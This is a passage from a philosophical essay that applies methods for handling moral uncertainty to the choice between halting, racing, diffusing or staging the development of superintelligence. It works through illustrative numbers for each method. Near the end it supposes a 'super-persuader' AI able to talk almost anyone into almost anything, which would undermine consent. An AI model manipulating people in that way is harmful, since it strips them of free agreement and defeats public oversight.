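She could act on the view she finds most plausible, which is the impersonal view, and so support the halt plan. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended this rule in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014). It fits how many people already behave when they call themselves utilitarians or libertarians and try to live accordingly. It also never requires anyone to compare how much is at stake on different views.

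The usual objection is that the rule ignores how badly things could go if the favourite view is wrong. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who must choose between three treatments and is evenly split on whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. Two treatments are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both, and they think Susan should choose it even though she is then certain to do something wrong.

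The rule's recommendation also depends on how the planner divides up the views. If she split the impersonal view into two versions that discounted later lives slightly differently, and gave them 23% and 22% credence, the person-affecting view would become her favourite. She would then support the race plan, even though her beliefs and concerns had barely changed.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives up the rule for a different reason. Suppose someone finds two views equally plausible and knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to 60%, but not which one. She will then choose between an option worth 5 on the newly favoured view and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both. If she follows the most likely view, she will reject the compromise whichever view the argument favours. But whichever view is true, there is only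 a 60% chance that the argument will support it, so on that view her policy is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, while always taking the compromise is worth 4. She can therefore see in advance that the policy is a mistake on both views.

### Averaging over the views

MacAskill and colleagues recommend treating doubt about values like doubt about facts when worth can be measured on a common scale across the views. The planner multiplies a plan's score on each view by her credence in that view and adds the results. The halt plan gets 0.45 × 0.980 + 0.35 × 0.594 + 0.20 × 0.862 = 0.822. The race plan gets 0.812 and the diffusion plan 0.825.

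One objection to this method is that a fundamental moral claim can't have a 45% chance of being true, since it must be either true in every possible world or false in every possible world. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same holds for mathematical claims. The thousandth digit of pi could not have been different, but someone who doesn't know it should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is 7.

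They also point out that people often can't tell which kind of doubt they have. Someone unsure whether chickens are persons may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes a being a person, and it would be odd if what she should eat depended on which it is. The same goes for a planner who is unsure what AI successors would be worth.

The diffusion plan leads only narrowly. If the planner keeps 20% credence in the despotism view, diffusion comes first only when her credence in the impersonal view is between about 35% and 47%. The race plan wins below that range and the halt plan wins above it. Replacing Bostrom's death rate with the actual one also puts the halt plan ahead, at 0.91 against 0.87 for diffusion.

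### Voting by rank

Some moral views rank acts without any measure of how much better one is than another. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is probably like this. On that view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. They suggest treating each view as a voter, weighted by the planner's credence in it, and using the Borda rule, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it.

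Their example of a judge shows why points are better than counting first choices. Julia can declare a man guilty, declare him innocent or order a retrial. She is confident that he is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill people if she says so today. She gives 35% probability to a view on which a guilty verdict is best, 34% to one on which a retrial is best, and 31% to one on which an innocent verdict is best. A retrial is second-best on both views where it isn't best, so it wins on points, with 1.34 against 0.96 for innocent and 0.70 for guilty.

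The diffusion plan is a similar compromise. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last, it scores 1.2, the halt plan 1.1 and the race plan 0.7. It also beats each of the other plans in a pairwise comparison, since 55% of the planner's credence favors it over the halt plan and 65% favors it over the race plan. MacAskill and colleagues reject voting rules that always choose the winner of such pairwise comparisons, because greater confidence in a view can lead these rules to a choice that is worse according to that view.

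The Borda rule has a weakness of its own, since the result depends on how people divide up the options. Suppose somebody proposes a second halt plan, identical to the first but with slightly worse inspections. Every view ranks it just below the original, so nobody has a reason to choose it. But adding it changes the winner. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four plans, the original halt plan now wins with 2.10 points to the diffusion plan's 1.75.

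### Bargaining between the views

Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), ask the planner to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks that view is to be right. Delegates can trade votes and amend proposals. In the version Newberry and Ord favour, delegates bargain as though an option with 45% of the votes had a 45% chance of winning, so even a small group has votes worth bargaining for.

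These delegates would not agree on any of the three plans. If each group voted for its favourite, the resulting lottery would have an expected score of 0.92 on the impersonal view. The diffusion plan scores only 0.90 on that view, so the impersonal group would refuse it, and the person-affecting group would refuse the halt plan. To agree, they would need a new plan, such as a halt whose supporters offer a huge programme of medical research during the wait. If the research halved the death rate, which is optimistic, all three groups would prefer this halt to the lottery, as long as the research would not happen without the deal.

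Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2019), use a formula from the mathematician John Nash. To score a plan, the planner takes its gain, according to each moral view, over what would happen if bargaining between the views failed. She raises each gain to the power of her credence in that view and multiplies the results. If failure would be as bad as extinction, the diffusion plan scores 0.820, the race plan 0.811 and the halt plan 0.802. Other assumptions about failure can change which plan scores highest. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that averaging is the better method overall.

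| Method | Halt plan | Race plan | Diffusion plan | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest view | 0.980 | 0.850 | 0.900 | Halt |
| Averaging | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.825 | Diffusion |
| Voting by rank | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | Diffusion |
| Bargaining (Nash's formula) | 0.802 | 0.811 | 0.820 | Diffusion |

The comparison shows that two people who agree on every forecast, and are equally unsure about the same values, could still choose different plans because they combine the values differently. The diffusion plan's narrow wins are no reason to support it in the real world, because they come from invented numbers.

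### Views without a common scale

The average of 0.825 treats a loss of 0.1 on the impersonal view as equal to a loss of 0.1 on the person-affecting view. This is hard to justify, since the impersonal view's losses include all later generations and may be far larger. If the impersonal view's losses count ten times as much, the averages become 4.79 for the halt plan, 4.47 for the diffusion plan and 4.25 for the race plan. The halt plan comes first even if those losses count only 10% more.

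Gustafsson considers this the main drawback of averaging. He compares a view that cares about people's total welfare with one that cares about their average welfare. If a unit of total welfare counts the same as a unit of average welfare, the average view has almost no influence, because any change in a large population's average means a far larger change in its total. But any other exchange rate between the two seems arbitrary.

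When views have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues would adjust each view's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread across the options. The views then have equal stakes before the planner weights them by her credences. On the shared forecast, the average scores are 0.27 for the halt plan, 0.11 for the diffusion plan and −0.37 for the race plan, so averaging now favours the halt.

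Gustafsson's case of the expected argument counts against both this adjustment and the Borda rule. With only two options, both methods follow the view with the higher credence, which in his case led to a policy worth 3.4 instead of 4. He thinks other methods that avoid comparing stakes have the same problem. The planner therefore has to choose between an exchange rate she can't justify and a method that sometimes leads to plainly bad choices. An uncertain exchange rate seems the smaller problem, because she can at least check whether her choice changes across a range of rates.

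### When a tiny credence decides everything

If a view's stakes are large enough, averaging lets it determine the choice even when the planner is almost sure that it is false. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Suppose the planner gives 0.1% credence to the view that AI successors are worth as much as humans and that each year of delay reduces the future's value by 0.1%. The race plan is best on that view. If that view's stakes count 2,000 times as much as those of the other views, the race plan also has the best average.

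The impersonal view can have the same effect. Bostrom's estimate for the Virgo Supercluster allows its stakes to be over ten trillion times larger than those of the person-affecting view. If they are, someone who gives the impersonal view a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, and is otherwise certain that only living people count, should support the halt plan.

Averaging across moral views fails when some of them contain absolute prohibitions. A planner may give a little credence to the view that banning research is infinitely wrong, which rules out the halt plan. But she should probably also give some credence to the view that endangering people without their consent is infinitely wrong, which rules out the other two plans. MacAskill and colleagues point out that nearly every option has some chance of being infinitely wrong and some chance of being infinitely right, so its average is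 undefined.

Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) that a tiny chance of something good enough can be better than a certain, modest benefit. One of his arguments starts with a 99% chance of saving a thousand lives, which seems better than saving one life for certain. If we repeatedly cut the chance by 1% of its current value and multiply the lives saved by a thousand, each new gamble seems better than the previous one, but after about 1,400 steps the chance of saving anybody is below one in a million. Anyone who prefers saving one life for certain to the last gamble must either reject one of these steps or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

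One reply is to cap how much any outcome can be worth. MacAskill and colleagues report that a cap makes the right choice depend oddly on how much value there was in the past, and that it leads to bizarre choices near the cap. Another reply is to ignore chances below some threshold. That would exclude a one-in-a-trillion chance, but any threshold is arbitrary, and the successor view determines the choice at a credence of 0.1%, a chance few people would ignore.

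A better reply for moral uncertainty is that Wilkinson's steps measure every gamble in lives saved, while different moral views may share no unit. MacAskill and colleagues suggest dividing credence between several ways of comparing views. In their example, a man could save lives by lying but has a 1% credence that lying is absolutely forbidden. He might assume that his views agree on how much a life is worth, or on how wrong a lie is. If he gives even a small credence to the second comparison, averaging favors lying.

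This helps the planner less than it helps the man in the example. She could keep the impersonal view's stakes fixed and allow that the person-affecting view's stakes might be just as large, so that both views matter. Or she could keep the person-affecting stakes fixed and allow that the impersonal stakes might be trillions of times larger, in which case the impersonal view would dominate again. Neither view settles which stakes to keep fixed. But a person with 45% credence in the impersonal view can favour the halt plan without being fanatical. The fanaticism objection is serious for people who find that view very unlikely and feel forced to act on it anyway.

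### Keeping options open

Common advice for people unsure which values are right is to avoid irreversible choices. This seems to favour a halt, because governments can lift a ban later, whereas extinction is permanent. If philosophers and AI researchers will know more in ten years, a planner who waits could choose with better information.

On the impersonal view, this is good advice because so little is lost by waiting. On the person-affecting view, a halt is itself irreversible for the people who die during it. The controls may be hard to reverse too. A halt keeps the option of building superintelligence later, but not in time for people who are now old.

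A staged plan is meant to avoid some of this loss by making the length of the wait depend on evidence. Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to make safe, and an early launch carries a 2% extinction risk if it is easy and a 28% risk if it is hard. The average risk is 15%, the same as in the race plan. The staged plan imposes the halt plan's controls for five years while researchers find out which is true. If safety is easy, developers launch in year five. If it is hard, the halt runs for the full twenty years and the risk falls to 2%. As before, the chance of despotism builds up by about 0.64% for each year of controls.

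With reliable tests, the staged plan scores 0.980 on the impersonal view, 0.730 on the person-affecting view and 0.906 on the despotism view. Its average is 0.878, compared with 0.825 for the diffusion plan, and it stays higher unless the tests wrongly clear more than about three-quarters of the dangerous cases. But on the impersonal view, a much lower error rate is enough to put the staged plan behind the full halt. If the tests wrongly clear one dangerous case in five, the staged plan scores 0.954 on that view and the full halt scores 0.980.

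The calculation assumes that governments would follow the evidence whether the results were good or bad. That may be the hardest part, because a government that expects to win a race might ignore bad results, and inspectors might find reasons to ignore good ones. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, for example, either superpower could keep the ban in place after the conditions for a launch had been met. Bostrom's proposal is also staged, but developers would reach the capability quickly and pause once they had the system.

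A staged plan also needs a risk threshold for going ahead, and people with different values would set it differently. In the earlier timing models, with the danger falling by 10% a year, launching was best once the risk fell to about 1% on the impersonal view and 19% on the person-affecting view. Agreeing to wait for evidence therefore postpones part of the disagreement. It may still help, since a test might show a risk below 1% or far above 19%, and people with either view would then agree on what to do next.

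Gustafsson's argument counts against a different kind of staging, in which the next step depends on which values seem right at the time. A government might halt AI development while its officials favour the impersonal view, then start racing when they come to favour the person-affecting one. Many people would die during the wait, and the hurried launch would then bring back much of the danger the wait was meant to remove. The government would do better to choose a plan that does reasonably well on both views and keep to it unless its officials' views change greatly.

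### Improvements that many views can accept

People can avoid choosing between values by looking for changes that are good on most of them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call their version of this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field assigns a direction to every point, like the arrows on a wind map. Bostrom and his colleagues treat someone's current political views as a point and ask in which direction the arrival of superintelligence should move her priorities.

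For example, let X be the importance a person gives to economic equality. The approach is to look for a rule f, where f(X) is the importance the person should give it once superintelligence arrives. The hope is that f has a simple pattern across many starting points. It might add the same amount to everyone's X. If f had no pattern, one would have to work out the answer separately for each ideology, and the approach would achieve nothing.

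Their clearest case is generosity. World output was about $81 trillion in 2017. If it grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it would be enough to give everybody $40,000 a year. A rich country that cared only slightly about foreigners could then end poverty abroad at almost no cost. People who disagree about how much to give should therefore agree that making sure the amount isn't zero has become more important. The same reasoning applies to any aim that people would happily support if it were cheap, such as better treatment of animals.

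A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger from superintelligence, so anyone who cares about fairness has a reason to want her to share the benefits. This matters most for the race plan, whose winner would have a lot of control over the gains. Sharing them would not mean that outsiders had consented, but it would weaken one of their possible complaints.

The medical research that the delegates bargained over would also be an improvement of this kind. If every plan included it and it halved the death rate during the wait, each plan would score higher on the person-affecting view and no lower on the other two. The averages would be 0.881 for the halt plan, 0.858 for the diffusion plan and 0.822 for the race plan. The halt plan would gain the most because it has the longest wait.

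The approach leaves the hardest choices open. Bostrom and colleagues want both fast progress and great caution, and they say that how much weight people give to getting benefits soon depends on their values. A weakly held value can get a small share of the money, but the decision to launch superintelligence can't be divided that way. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim that their list of aims is complete, and they leave concrete proposals to later work.

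Not everyone would accept every item on the list either. One is the ability to take drastic measures, such as intensive global surveillance, to be used only if the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophe. But somebody who fears lasting despotism may think the ability would be dangerous as soon as it existed, and so see this item as a step backwards.

### One person's doubt and a society's disagreement

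The same arithmetic could apply to a country in which 45% of citizens hold the impersonal view, 35% the person-affecting view and 20% the despotism view. But disagreement among citizens differs from the planner's uncertainty, because she can lower her credence in a view when an argument for it fails, while a citizen's vote counts the same however bad his reasons are.

Citizens can also lie about their preferences. In a ranked vote, if half of the halt's supporters pretended to like the diffusion plan least, it would fall from 1.2 points to 0.975, and the halt plan would win with 1.1. If all of them did, the race plan would win with 1.15, the worst result for the people who lied. Resistance to this kind of tactical voting matters a great deal in an election, though MacAskill and colleagues say it doesn't matter when one person is weighing moral views, since she has no reason to deceive herself.

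More important, people have rights, unlike moral views. A planner who chooses the diffusion plan does not wrong the impersonal view, but if a government chooses it, the consent argument applies to citizens who lost the vote and to people abroad who had no vote. An American official could weigh every moral view carefully without consulting anyone in Indonesia.

The imagined delegates have influence in proportion to how plausible their views are, but a government's influence in bargaining depends on what it can do if talks fail. A country that could win a race alone can demand more than one that could not, even if its moral position is worse. Agreements between states will therefore tend to reflect power, which is a reason to want rules that protect people with little power.

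AI could also undermine the procedures that societies use to settle such disagreements. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Consent would then no longer be good evidence that people had freely agreed. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might count only if the person had their own capable AI adviser. A staged plan that put off a public vote until very advanced systems existed could run into this problem. A society that wants voters to decide therefore has a reason to agree on the procedure, and perhaps the share of votes needed to pass, before then.
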